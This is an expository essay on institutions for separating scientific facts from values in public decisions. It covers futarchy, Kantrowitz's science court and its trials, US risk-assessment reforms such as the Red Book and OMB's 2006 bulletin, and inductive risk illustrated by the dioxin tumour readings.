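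Interested parties might also try to get a favourable decision by trading at a loss. In Hanson's model this can make prices less accurate, but it does not push them in a predictable direction, because other traders allow for it. The chance to win the manipulators' money also attracts speculators.

Hanson's short manifesto *Futarchy* describes the system as "as yet untried", and no country has adopted it since. The closest thing to a real trial has come from organisations that run on blockchains. MetaDAO, which started in 2023, decides on proposals by comparing the price of its own token in two conditional markets, one for the proposal passing and one for it failing. This tests whether betting can guide real choices, but it hardly tests the division between facts and values, because token holders mostly want the price to rise and so have little need to vote on what to value.

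## The science court and the power-line referee

In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who founded the Avco Everett Research Laboratory, proposed leaving a government's factual questions to a public hearing in which scientists on opposite sides would question one another. Futarchy would leave those questions to a betting market. Kantrowitz called his proposal an Institution for Scientific Judgment, and journalists renamed it the science court in 1976.

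Kantrowitz wrote about what he called mixed decisions, which depend partly on unsettled science and partly on politics or morals. He distrusted scientific committees, the usual source of advice, because their members often had preconceived ideas and little public accountability. According to *Science Court* (Jurs 2010), Kantrowitz made three recommendations in his original 1967 article: separating the scientific part of a decision from the rest, separating the people who judge from the people who argue, and publishing the results. He added cross-examination in 1975.

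### How the court would work

In 1976 a presidential task force chaired by Kantrowitz worked out a procedure in which two teams of experts would argue for opposing scientific positions. A neutral referee would collect the factual statements behind each team's case, find out which ones the other team accepted, and try to mediate the remaining differences. The agreed statements would go into the final report without a hearing.

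A panel of scientists from neighbouring fields, who could follow the evidence but had not worked on the question themselves, would judge the disputed statements. Each side could cross-examine the other. The judges would then rule on each statement or report that the evidence did not allow a ruling, and they could suggest research to fill the gap. They would give no advice on policy. *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts* (Field, 2000) quotes the task force as having "no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth". The task force hoped only to give urgent decisions a defensible technical basis.

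Stoto's board would have reported a range of reasonable probabilities, whereas the science court would have ruled on statements. A ruling is easier to use, but it doesn't show how much doubt the judges were willing to accept. A ballistics expert's report that a bullet is "unsafe" has the same problem.

Some critics also thought that adversarial hearings reward winning more than accuracy, and others feared that lesser-known scientists would be unable to challenge the court's findings. Richard Talbott argued that anyone competent to judge a technical dispute would probably have firm views on it already. Choosing judges from neighbouring fields was meant to reduce that problem, but those judges would have less expertise in the subject.

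### Why no full court met

For a few months a trial seemed likely. About 250 people attended a meeting on the proposal in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead arrived as the proposal's most celebrated critic and ended up endorsing a trial. By January 1977, 28 scientific organisations had also endorsed one. Then Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president. The sociologist Mazur (1993), a member of the task force, recalls in *The Science Court* that the new administration had other priorities. Kantrowitz's explanation was that elected officials did not want to lose their freedom to state the scientific facts as they liked.

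The best chance of a full trial came in Minnesota, where two utilities planned a 400-kilovolt power line across the west of the state. Physics Today's *DOE uses science-court concept; Minnesota does not* reported in 1978 that federal agencies had refused to let the line follow interstate highways because it would be unsightly, and that state agencies had ruled out wildlife areas. The utilities therefore proposed routes diagonally across many farmers' fields. Governor Rudy Perpich suggested a science court in March 1977, and officials at the Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation were willing to fund it.

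Perpich and the utilities wanted the science court to consider only health and safety. The farmers also wanted it to consider whether the line was needed, where else it could go, how it would affect farming, and the use of eminent domain, the legal power to take land from unwilling owners. They wanted the governor to be the judge. Perpich rejected both requests in the spring of 1978, and the court never met.

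By then the dispute had become violent. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy* records that Perpich made 175 state troopers available in January 1978 to control protests in one county. Vandals later toppled 16 towers, but the line began operating in August 1979.

Barry Casper, a physicist, and Paul Wellstone, a political scientist, interviewed farmers involved in the protest and concluded that they objected mainly to losing land without their consent for a social need they doubted, rather than to health risks. Health received so much attention partly because protesters could raise it through environmental impact statements and similar procedures. By the substitution test, a farmer with these objections would still have opposed the line after accepting everything the utilities said about health. Some of the remaining dispute was factual, though, because the need for the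 line depended on how much electricity people would use.

Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, concluded from the Minnesota case that a science court could help with narrow regulatory questions while a controversy was still among scientists, but not once it had reached the public. A 1977 review of fusion energy, in which nobody was defending a farm as people were in Minnesota, fits this view. The US Department of Energy had advocates and critics argue over eleven reactor concepts before an expert panel, and critics sometimes came to support a concept when its advocates produced convincing evidence.

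### Claims that sound factual

Before a court can hear a dispute, its referee needs statements that evidence could show to be wrong. Mazur and colleagues illustrate why with an imaginary opponent of apple juice, who asserts that drinking five gallons of it a year is harmful. To reject this claim, judges would need evidence that apple juice has no effect on any form of illness or death. Defenders of apple juice could only report that they had found no harm in the illnesses they had studied. The court therefore could not reject the claim, and the public might take the court's report as a reason to worry.

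A scientist who opposed supersonic airliners proposed a real claim with a similar fault. The claim was that by 1971 there was enough evidence to "establish probable cause" that releasing 1.8 million tons of nitrogen oxides a year at an altitude of 20 kilometres would reduce ozone by a global average of "up to 20 percent". Despite the precise figures, a loss of 0.1% is also "up to 20 percent", so an opponent would have to show there would be no loss at all. "Probable cause" is also a legal phrase with no clear scientific criterion.

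More exact wording can also mislead. Suppose the claim is that people exposed to a certain dose of radiation will have "significantly more" colon cancers. In statistics, this usually means that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. If the figure were 6%, the judges would have to rule against the claim even though the data suggested that radiation had caused cancers.

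Mazur and colleagues do not think experts usually word their claims this way as a trick. They think an expert with few resources who challenges an established position is likely to become defensive and avoid saying anything the other side could clearly refute.

### Mazur's trial of the referee

Mazur tested the referee's role in a dispute over high-voltage lines in New York State. Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, of the Veterans Administration Hospital in Syracuse, had argued in public hearings that the lines' electromagnetic fields might be dangerous. Mazur approached them and four experts who had argued that the fields were not hazardous. The two sides had been involved in the controversy from 1974 to 1977 but had almost no direct contact with each other.

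He introduced himself as nonpartisan and asked everyone to help him draw up and criticise a list of disputed facts. Only Becker and Marino supplied a list. It made three claims:

1. Extremely low-frequency fields can cause biological effects in people exposed to them.
2. The fields from high-voltage lines are likely to cause such effects.
3. No biological effect that is likely to occur can be shown to be harmless.

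Most of the other experts called the list vague and untestable. "Biological effects" could mean almost anything, and refuting the first claim would require proving that the fields could not have any effect. The second claim gave no criterion for "likely". The third, like the apple juice claim, could be refuted only by proving that no hazard existed.

After three years of public argument, a few letters also cleared up a misunderstanding and removed one of the points in dispute. Becker and Marino had begun with what the fields *can* do because they believed that at least one of their opponents considered biological effects impossible. That expert told Mazur that he held no such view.

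Becker and Marino then wrote a new list in the form of epidemiological hypotheses, which are claims about differences in health between groups of people. Their hypotheses were that people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a 765-kilovolt line of a specified design would be more likely than an unexposed group to show differences in growth, biological stress, nervous and cardiovascular function, and behaviour. The list's examples of what to measure included height, blood pressure and reaction time. An opponent could now refute the claims by comparing the two groups and finding no more difference than chance would produce.

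Two of the four experts found the new list specific enough to disagree with where it concerned humans, and one did not comment. The fourth called it "almost impossible to judge" from current knowledge or a reasonable experiment. He wanted a better description of the field and the length of exposure, and a complete list of measurements, so that Becker and Marino could not respond to a negative result by proposing something else to measure. Mazur ended the trial there because he thought it had already shown that a referee could isolate the factual issues.

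A complete list would have created a different problem, the risk of false positives. The revised claims include 18 measurements. If the fields had no effect, a study that tested each measurement at the usual 5% level would still have about a 60% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference, assuming the measurements were independent. A referee therefore has to ask what could wrongly confirm a claim as well as what could refute it.

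The new claims also concerned differences between groups rather than hazards. A difference in reaction time might be harmless, so a policymaker who accepted that the fields caused one would still need to know how large it was and how it affected people's lives. Becker and Marino had made their claims easier to test partly by making them less directly relevant to policy.

To be suitable for a referee, a claim must specify the exposure, the people, the outcome and the comparison, and state in advance what result would count against it. It must not include a policy judgment such as "acceptable", and the study needed to test it must be feasible. The table applies these requirements to three of the claims, using invented figures.

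| Original claim | Problem | A more testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Apple juice is harmful | Covers every possible illness | Adults who drink five gallons a year have at least 10% more stomach ulcers than similar adults who drink none |
| Ozone will fall by "up to 20 percent" | Any loss, however small, would fit | Ozone will fall by at least 10% within 20 years |
| Fields are "likely" to cause "biological effects" | No criterion for either term | After five years in a field of stated strength, average blood pressure is at least 5 points higher than in an unexposed group |

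The New York trial is encouraging but limited evidence. It involved six experts and one dispute. The referee, a proponent of testing the science court, judged the result himself. He later published the account with Becker and Marino, although he says he acted independently of them during the trial.

Kantrowitz later ran similar hearings at universities, on the chemicals that leaked at Love Canal in New York State and on the "Star Wars" missile defence system. Looking back on all these trials, Mazur reports that experts usually disagreed about fewer facts than anyone had expected. They could not resolve the remaining disagreements with current knowledge, usually because suitable data did not exist. He therefore proposed dropping the judges, since they would predictably report that nobody could yet answer the question. The referee would publish what the two sides agreed and disagreed about.

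This supports the claim that experts can produce comparable assessments, but counts against the claim that only values divide the parties once they have done so. Two officials who cared equally about health could, like Ana and Ben, assign different probabilities to an unresolved effect and vote differently on the power line.

### Who chooses the questions

The main objection to the science court was that someone has to define the problem before scientists can examine it, and that defining it is already a political act. Casper raised this objection in 1976. A 1993 report issued under Vice President Al Gore dismissed the court on similar grounds, questioning whether anyone could separate scientific issues from policy issues.

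Kantrowitz (1995), in *The Separation of Facts and Values*, replied that "you can better separate facts and values if you try". He conceded that deciding to separate them was itself a value judgment. But he thought officials who did not try would be tempted to bias the facts in favour of their policies. This would hide from the public where its values differed from those of the officials.

Mazur called the objection a red herring. He thought only blatant policy values had to be removed, and the trials had never had serious difficulty removing them. Experts could ask whether the chemicals at Love Canal had made the neighbours ill without first deciding what to do about the neighbours or the chemical industry.

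These replies show that people can word a question factually, but not who should choose the question. In Minnesota, "Does the line endanger health?" was a reasonable factual question. But putting only that question before the court would have favoured the utilities, even if every statement in the court's report had been accurate and free of policy values. A reassuring answer would have weakened the protest, while the farmers' doubts about the need for the line went unexamined.

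Kantrowitz accepted part of this criticism. He told Physics Today that a broader forum was possible if the science court dealt only with the factual basis of each issue. It could have examined forecasts of electricity demand, for example. Letting each side add factual questions would have made the choice of topics fairer, but someone else would still have had to address the farmers' objection to losing land without consent.

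The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk would give up the strict separation of facts from values. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), she proposes a court in which scientists argue for two opposing policies, such as a strict and a looser pandemic lockdown, and a jury of randomly selected citizens chooses between them. This would let the public see how far the scientists disagree and keep the decision away from a panel of experts. But if the jury chose the looser policy, nobody could tell from the verdict whether jurors expected fewer deaths or cared more about personal freedom.

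### Why the safe-line experts refused a hearing

Mazur had a workable list of disputed facts but still could not arrange a debate in New York. The experts who thought the lines safe did not want to take part in any science court procedure. One called the adversary approach "anti-science". Another said that a hearing might give Marino's arguments undeserved scientific credence. A third worried that an untested court might contradict the National Academy of Sciences and disrupt the country's electricity system.

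Mazur found the same pattern in every trial. The side that was losing the policy fight wanted to take part, and the side that was winning had to be prodded. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a utility has a 90% chance of getting its line approved. A favourable finding would raise that to 95%, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 40%. If q is the chance of a favourable finding, a hearing helps the utility only if

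95q + 40(1 − q) > 90,

which requires q to be above about 91%. A utility that was 80% sure of winning the scientific argument would still do better to stay away. Its opponents have only a 10% chance of stopping the line, so by the same arithmetic they would gain from a hearing if they had more than about a 9% chance of winning it. Refusing a hearing is therefore weak evidence that a party doubts its own science.

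A body that depends on volunteers will often lack the side it most needs, unless that side has something to lose by refusing to take part. Kantrowitz thought the fusion review had worked because the Department of Energy could impose the procedure, whereas Minnesota's governor could not. The threat of a science court may sometimes be enough. In 1977 the editor of the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* proposed one on routine breast x-rays, and he reported that the possibility had led the relevant medical societies to agree on guidelines.

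Kantrowitz also wanted scientists to enforce a norm among themselves that anyone who advised the public or officials on policy should be ready to answer questions from expert opponents in public. Refusing would then damage a scientist's reputation. Mazur's version has no judges, and Field questions whether it would give the winning side enough reason to negotiate. The process might need a third party with the power to declare the evidence inadequate, because defenders of the status quo seldom bargain until they face a possible loss.

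Even if both sides attended, a report might not change their positions. Mazur and colleagues expected the main benefit to go to people who had not yet taken a side but whose interests were at stake. If a court found real grounds to doubt the safety of fluoridated water, for example, they thought uninvolved people would join the opposition to it. If a court found no scientific basis for objections to power lines, support would probably move towards the utilities. None of the trials measured whether uncommitted people changed their minds.

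If the wider public gains most, there is a good case for funding the exercise publicly and giving neither side a veto. A referee could publish one side's claims when the other stayed away. But the safe-line experts' criticism had made Becker and Marino's first list testable, and a referee working with only one side would have to find such criticism elsewhere.

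## United States proposals for a central risk assessment body and a common standard

In February 1980 Representative William Wampler proposed a National Science Council of 15 full-time scientists, a more permanent body than a science court, which would have taken up one dispute at a time. Under his bill, which became H.R. 638 in the next Congress, any party to a formal dispute about a harmful substance could have sent the scientific questions to the council, and its answer would have bound the agency concerned. The American Industrial Health Council, an industry group, preferred a part-time panel under the National Academy of Sciences, whose findings would stand unless someone rebutted them.

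Both plans responded to critics who said that the four federal agencies regulating long-term health hazards, such as cancer-causing chemicals, assessed the same substances separately and reached inconsistent results. Congress asked the National Research Council, the Academy's operating arm, whether to separate risk assessment from regulation, whether one organisation could do the assessments for every agency, and whether all agencies could follow uniform guidelines. The council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which officials usually call the Red Book, broadly rejected the first two ideas and supported uniform guidelines.

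The closest thing to a test of such a tribunal had not gone well. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had created boards of inquiry, in which three independent scientists could hear a technical dispute in place of a judge. According to the National Academies, the FDA had used a board only once, for the sweetener aspartame. The parties argued at length about the board's membership and procedures, and the process took more than a year. The board concluded that the FDA should not approve aspartame, but the agency's commissioner rejected that conclusion, questioning the board's science and correcting its reading of the legal test for approving a food additive.

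### Assessment and management

The committee divided risk assessment into four steps:

1. Hazard identification: deciding whether a substance can cause a disease at all.
2. Dose-response assessment: estimating how the chance of the disease rises with the dose.
3. Exposure assessment: estimating who takes in the substance, how much and for how long.
4. Risk characterisation: combining dose-response and exposure into an estimate of the harm, with its uncertainty.

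In risk management, officials decide what to do by weighing the estimated harm against cost, feasibility and politics. Under the precaution rule, assessors would supply the probability and the physical consequences, and managers would supply the values.

In practice, some policy enters the assessment too. The Red Book's first chapter, *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, lists 25 points in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment where assessors may have to choose among several methods because the science does not settle which to use. Some methods make the same substance look more dangerous, and an assessor may pick one for that reason. The committee called these choices "risk assessment policy" to distinguish them from the policy of deciding what to regulate. Some philosophers go further and argue that assessors cannot avoid value judgments.

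### Default assumptions

A default assumption is a rule an agency sets in advance to fill a gap in the evidence. In cancer assessment, there is a large gap between the doses scientists give animals and the doses people are exposed to. In a typical experiment of the time, one group of animals received the highest dose they could tolerate, a second group received half of that, and a third received none. People's doses are often thousands of times lower, so the assessor has to extrapolate far below the tested doses.

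Suppose each group has 50 mice. None of the untreated mice develop tumours, but five do at a dose of 50 units a day and ten do at 100 units. One assessor draws a straight line down to zero, so that any dose carries some risk. Another assumes a threshold of 10 units, below which the chemical does no harm, and draws a straight line upwards from there.

| Daily dose | Mice with tumours | Predicted risk, no threshold | Predicted risk, threshold of 10 |
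|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 of 50 | 20% | 20% |
| 50 | 5 of 50 | 10% | 8.9% |
| 0.05 | Not tested | 0.01% | 0 |

The two predictions differ by about half a mouse at the middle dose, so the experiment cannot show which is correct. But if a million people take in 0.05 units a day and respond as mice do, the first line implies 100 extra cancers and the second implies none.

A bigger experiment would help only a limited amount. The largest on record in 1983 used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raises tumours by 1%. Its results for bladder cancer seemed to show a threshold, but when analysts replotted them on a finer scale, tumours rose with the dose even at the lowest doses. Models without a threshold can also give very different estimates. In the committee's example, three models estimated the dose of a nitrosamine that would give cancer to one rat in a million.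 Their estimates were 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, the highest being 90 times the lowest.

If the agency's default is "no threshold", both assessors in the mouse example will report 100 cancers. This makes their work consistent and lets officials compare chemicals. But the assessors still disagree about whether a threshold exists, and nobody could tell that from their reports. Comparable assessments are supposed to show where experts really differ, but a default can obscure this as easily as mismatched methods that create false differences.

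The committee wanted assessors to be free to depart from a default when specific evidence about a chemical justified it. Deciding how much evidence is enough is again partly a judgment about which error is worse.

### Why the committee rejected a central body

Assessors have to make policy choices as they work, so the committee thought that moving assessment to a separate organisation would only transfer those choices to the new body, which would then have to answer for them politically. The move might have kept policy out if assessment had been pure science.

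The committee also thought that assessors and regulators need to talk to each other. To estimate how many cancers a workplace limit would prevent, assessors have to know which limits the agency is considering, and new options often come up during the assessment. Regulators need to hear from the assessors how weak the evidence is. A separate body would probably have caused delays, and agencies that sent it all their assessments might have lost the expertise to understand them. Above all, the committee blamed bad assessments on missing data, which reorganisation would not supply.

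The committee had only weak evidence on whether separating assessors from regulators improves assessments. It compared agencies that kept the two close with agencies that kept them apart, and found that neither arrangement clearly produced better assessments. But the agencies also differed in their laws, staff and history, and the committee had to rely heavily on its members' experience. The comparison neither supports a central body nor shows that one would do worse.

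### What it recommended instead

In *Recommendations*, the closing chapter of its report, the National Academies committee asked agencies to write down each important assessment before deciding whether to regulate, to mark which parts rested on policy, and to publish it. Independent scientists would review the assessment, but the agency would not have to accept their criticisms. When two agencies were likely to regulate the same substance soon, their scientists would assess it together.

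The committee wanted one central body, a Board on Risk Assessment Methods, preferably at the National Academy of Sciences. The board would draft guidelines for all agencies but would not assess chemicals, review anyone's assessment or settle disputes. Unlike Stoto's board, it would deal only with methods, at a stage when nobody could yet see which company would gain from a choice.

Government would then choose the defaults. The board would recommend a method if scientists agreed on one. If they disagreed, it would rule out methods that had no scientific support, comment on the rest, and leave the choice to public officials. Committee members disagreed about whether the board should also name the method it considered best supported. Some thought this would be useful if the board labelled it as its members' judgment. Others thought it would suggest a certainty that did not exist and draw scientists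 into recommending policy.

The committee cited a panel on formaldehyde as an example of a joint assessment that worked. In 1980 the National Toxicology Program brought together government scientists, including some from the regulatory agencies, to examine whether formaldehyde causes cancer. Scientists accepted the panel's assessment, but the agencies did not all regulate formaldehyde the same way afterwards. Differing values could explain this, but the agencies also had different laws to apply and, as a factual matter, different groups of exposed people to consider.

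The EPA says it built the Red Book's principles into its practice. The Red Book committee did not expect these principles to end the arguments. It warned that many reform proposals rested on the hope that moving the assessors would produce regulations the critics liked better.

### One standard for every agency

In January 2006 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, tried to standardise risk assessment across the whole government. Its *Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin* (2006) set out "uniform, minimum standards" for assessing hazards as different as toxic chemicals, epidemics and collapsing bridges. The Red Book committee had considered placing its methods board in OMB, but worried that any office so close to the president would lack independence. OMB's attempt is therefore a better test of a common standard than of an impartial body.

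OMB and seven other departments and agencies asked the National Research Council to review the draft. The council's *Scientific Review of the Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin* (2007) called the draft "fundamentally flawed", and the reviewers unanimously recommended withdrawing it.

Much of the dispute was about which number an agency should put first. OMB wanted any quantitative assessment to give a range of plausible risks. If the assessment supported a regulation, the range would have to include "central or expected estimates", and the most influential assessments would have to highlight central estimates alongside the high and low ones. In its *Public Comment Regarding Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin* (2006), the Competitive Enterprise Institute welcomed central estimates as a replacement for worst-case scenarios.

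An assessor who reports only a worst case has already decided how cautious the government should be, much as Arthur D. Little did with its casualty estimates for Point Conception. A central estimate with a range would leave more of that decision to officials.

OMB had not settled on one meaning of "central." In its notes, it allowed the mean of a distribution, an average weighted by the plausibility of different assumptions, or whichever estimate someone judged most representative, and it used "central" and "expected" as synonyms. The National Research Council reviewers pointed out that an expected value is a mean, whereas a central estimate can also be a median.

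Suppose the assessors in the mouse example think it 60% likely that the chemical has a threshold. There is then a 60% chance of no extra cancers and a 40% chance of 100. The expected number is 40, which neither model predicts, and the median is zero. An agency could call either figure central, and its choice could decide the policy.

The reviewers cited a 1994 Research Council warning against averaging fundamentally different predictions without considering the decision that each would lead to. An official who cares only about the expected number of cancers, as the precaution rule assumes, still needs the average of 40. But an official who would pay extra to rule out 100 cancers needs to see both predictions, as does one who could delay the decision and pay for research on the threshold.

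A central estimate can also hide differences between people. Suppose 5% of a town's residents have heart disease and each faces a 1 in 1,000 risk from polluted air, while everyone else faces none. The mean risk is 1 in 20,000 and the median is zero. More research would not shrink the gap between the two groups, because the difference is real. Carbon monoxide follows a similar pattern, since slightly raised levels in the blood can disturb the heartbeat of people with heart conditions. Whether to design an air standard around the typical resident or the heart patients is a question of values, and an agency that highlights one figure for the whole town has partly answered it. The Center for Effective Government's *Criticism of Draft Risk Assessment Bulletin May Delay Implementation* made the same complaint about "expected" risk and vulnerable groups.

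OMB's notes contained much of the remedy because they cited the Safe Drinking Water Act. Under that act, an assessment should name each population and give its expected or central risk, with upper and lower bounds. In the town, this would mean separate figures for people with and without heart disease.

### Why one format did not suit every hazard

Some users need a single cautious number. When NASA set limits for chemicals in spacecraft air, the engineers designing the air-cleaning systems asked for one target. NASA gave them a level it thought would protect the crew, with no central estimate or range, and explained the uncertainties in its supporting documents.

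OMB described an adverse effect as one that typically impairs the whole organism, which made it hard to decide what to count for infectious diseases. Most people who catch polio never feel ill, but they can shed the virus for weeks and infect others, so an assessor who counted only illness would miss part of the danger. The EPA's goal for treating surface water therefore limits infections, rather than cases of disease, to one per 10,000 people a year.

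OMB had tried to allow for such variety with phrases like "where feasible". The reviewers asked who would decide what was feasible, and whether officials could demand more of studies whose results they disliked. They also faulted OMB for neglecting defaults and the criteria for departing from them, because an agency without clear rules can more easily steer an assessment to the answer it wants.

They recommended that OMB set only general principles and that each agency write its own technical guidance, working jointly with agencies that face similar hazards. The Red Book committee had wanted uniform guidelines, but it had started with cancer, and even there it doubted that one set of rules could cover exposure through food, air and water. Together, the two reports support common methods for hazards of the same kind, but neither gives much reason to think that the same format would work for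 a pesticide and a dam.

Leaving the methods to the agencies also has a danger, which the 2007 review illustrates with NASA's history. In 1969 NASA began to develop numerical safety goals for crewed spaceflight, but it did not adopt them, explaining that managers would take the numbers too literally. The inquiry into the 1986 *Challenger* disaster revealed another reason. The first estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure were so high that publishing them would have threatened the space programme. An outside body would have had less reason to withhold those estimates.

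OMB withdrew the bulletin in September 2007. In its place, *Updated Principles for Risk Analysis* (Dudley and Hays, 2007) reaffirmed general principles from 1995. Under one of these, agencies should distinguish assessment from management, but this "does not mean separation". A policy can change how people behave, and so change the risk that assessors are trying to estimate.

### Bringing decision-makers in earlier

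Two other Research Council reports proposed giving decision-makers and the public more say before an assessment begins. *Understanding Risk* (1996) argued that officials and the people affected should help frame the problem, and that discussion and analysis should alternate after that. Otherwise, scientists might accurately answer the wrong question, as a court limited to health questions might have done in Minnesota.

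The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) kept the Red Book's four steps but added a planning stage before them. Officials and assessors would first list the ways of reducing a hazard, then design an assessment to compare them. For a dangerous solvent, the options might be better ventilation or a substitute, and listing them would show early on that the substitute needed assessing too. Officials who help set the questions may also try to influence the answers, so the committee kept the conceptual distinction between assessment and management.

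The 2009 committee also wanted agencies to state their unstated defaults explicitly. For example, an agency that leaves a chemical out of its calculations because nobody has tested it is in effect assuming that the chemical is harmless. The committee took a new view of thresholds as well. Even if every person has one, other exposures and existing illness will already have brought some people close to theirs, so a small extra dose could harm a few people in a large population without affecting most of them.

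In May 2025, President Donald Trump revived the argument about cautious assumptions by signing an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It directs agencies to be open about how likely their assumptions are, and to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" ones only where the law requires it or where they are otherwise pertinent. For a chemical like the one in the mouse example, nobody can say with much confidence how likely the no-threshold assumption is, so an official who calls it overly precautionary is judging partly by the consequences of being wrong. A senior appointee in each agency supervises the process for handling alleged violations of the order, whereas the Red Book committee wanted an independent board.

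## The dioxin tumour counts and value judgments inside an assessment

The Red Book committee accepted that assessors make policy choices when the science does not settle which method to use. Some philosophers think that value judgments also affect the data themselves. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas gives a well-known example in which different pathologists read the same microscope slides of rat livers years apart and counted different numbers of tumours.

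The slides came from a study of the most toxic of the dioxins, a family of chemicals produced as by-products of some industrial processes. Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave it to rats for two years and then examined the animals' organs. Regulators relied heavily on the results for female rats' livers when they decided how much dioxin to allow in the environment. Kociba's team published its tumour counts in 1978. Robert Squire read the slides again in 1980 at the EPA's request. In 1990 a contractor called PATHCO had seven pathologists read them again for the paper industry, whose mills released dioxin when they bleached pulp.

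| Daily dose (nanograms per kg of body weight) | Rats with liver tumours: Dow, 1978 | Squire for the EPA, 1980 | Seven pathologists for the paper industry, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

At 10 nanograms, Squire counted three times as many rats with tumours as the 1990 group did. Part of the gap may come from the new classification of rat liver abnormalities that pathologists adopted in the mid-1980s. The seven pathologists of 1990 all used this classification but still disagreed about how to apply it. They resorted to majority votes, and an article describing the exercise called four votes out of seven a consensus.

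Squire also counted more tumours among the control rats, which received no dioxin, so subtracting the control rate narrows the gap between the readings. The excess at 10 nanograms is then about 35 percentage points in Squire's reading, 30 in Dow's and 16 in the 1990 reading. The threefold difference in tumours becomes a 2.3-fold difference in the apparent effect of dioxin. The EPA's *Carcinogenicity of TCDD in Animals* (2003) has slightly different figures for 1978, with 18 affected rats at 10 nanograms instead of 20. In all three readings, 10 nanograms is still the lowest dose with a detectable effect on liver tumours.

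### The argument from inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a hypothesis. The philosopher Carl Hempel introduced the term in 1965, but Richard Rudner had already made the main argument in 1953:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never establishes a hypothesis with certainty, so either decision may be wrong.
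3. How much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad each error would be.
4. Deciding how bad an error would be is a value judgment, so scientists have to make value judgments as part of their work.

In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas illustrates the third premise with hospitals and courts. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart attack patients, because missing a real heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. A court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

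Suppose a pathologist thinks there is a 30% chance that a borderline slide shows a tumour, but has to write either "tumour" or "no tumour". A false alarm makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation. A missed tumour makes it look safer and may leave people with too little protection. If the pathologist considers a missed tumour four times as bad as a false alarm, the expected costs are:

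- writing "tumour": 0.7 × 1 = 0.7
- writing "no tumour": 0.3 × 4 = 1.2

So the pathologist writes "tumour". A colleague who thinks the two errors are equally bad compares 0.7 with 0.3 and writes "no tumour". In general, "tumour" is the better answer when its probability is above

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed tumour),

which is 20% for the first pathologist and 50% for the second. Now suppose that a group of 50 rats has 10 clear tumours and 12 borderline slides like this one. The first pathologist reports 22 tumours and the second reports 10. An official reading the two reports would think that the pathologists disagreed about the slides, when in fact they disagree only about which error is worse.

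Hiding the dose group from pathologists is an obvious precaution, but their strictness could still affect the comparison between dosed rats and controls. It would roughly cancel out if they were equally strict with every slide and borderline slides were equally common in every group, and neither condition was safe to assume here. At the two higher doses, signs of acute liver poisoning were visible under the microscope, so an experienced pathologist could tell that those rats had received a lot of dioxin. Most of the borderline slides also came from those groups, so even a consistently applied rule would change dioxin's apparent effect.

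Rudner and Hempel focused on the final decision about a hypothesis. Douglas argues that the same problem comes up earlier, whenever scientists choose a method, describe their data or interpret them. For example, a stricter test of statistical significance produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. Using more animals would reduce both, but a two-year cancer study with only 200 rats cost roughly $3 million.

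A larger choice in interpreting the dioxin results was whether to assume that the chemical has a threshold. The rats on 1 nanogram had no more tumours than the controls, but a study with 50 rats per dose could not have detected an increase of one percentage point. Scientists usually assume that radiation has no threshold, because a single hit can produce the mutant cell that starts a tumour. Dioxin, however, does not appear to damage DNA directly. It seems to promote the growth of cells that are already abnormal, and nobody knew whether such promotion has a threshold.

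The 1990 group found tumours in 27 livers at the two higher doses, and 26 of those livers also showed acute poisoning. Supporters of a threshold pointed to this overlap because acute poisoning normally has a threshold. But the EPA noted that high doses poison male rats' livers without giving them liver tumours, so poisoning cannot fully explain the tumours. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, a much bigger difference than that between the tumour counts.

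Douglas does not let values count as evidence. Wanting dioxin to be harmless is no reason to believe that it is. Values also do not matter when the chance of error is negligible, or when an error would have no effect outside the field, as in some research on atom beams.

### Reporting probabilities instead of verdicts

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected the first premise. He argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decision to others. Both pathologists in the example would then write "30%" on each borderline slide. An official would see 10 clear tumours and 12 possible ones, with an expected total of 13.6, which matches both pathologists' own estimate.

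Rudner anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the claim that the probability is 30%, which could also be wrong. Douglas concludes that reporting probabilities only moves the value judgment to the choice of which probability to accept. MacGillivray disagrees in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, because uncertainty about a probability can be included in the probability itself. If a pathologist thinks the chance of a tumour is equally likely to be 20% or 40%, the overall chance is still 30%. Assessors can state separately how much they expect new data to change their minds, much as climate panels attach levels of confidence to their findings.

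MacGillivray's arithmetic works when an assessor has numbers to put into it, but Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, reply that people's degrees of belief are often too vague to supply them. An assessor also has to decide how many sources of error to investigate and how precise a probability to give. Some errors are hard to quantify. Epidemiologists often learn the cause of death from death certificates, which are especially unreliable for soft-tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer. Douglas points out that nobody knows the error rate well enough to carry it through the calculations.

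Official reporting scales again require scientists to give something close to a verdict. The EPA described dioxin as "carcinogenic to humans". The National Academies reviewed the agency's assessment in a chapter titled *Cancer* and found strong evidence for the weaker description, "likely to be carcinogenic to humans". A scientist whose judgment falls near the boundary between two such labels has to pick one, and can reasonably consider which mistake would be worse.

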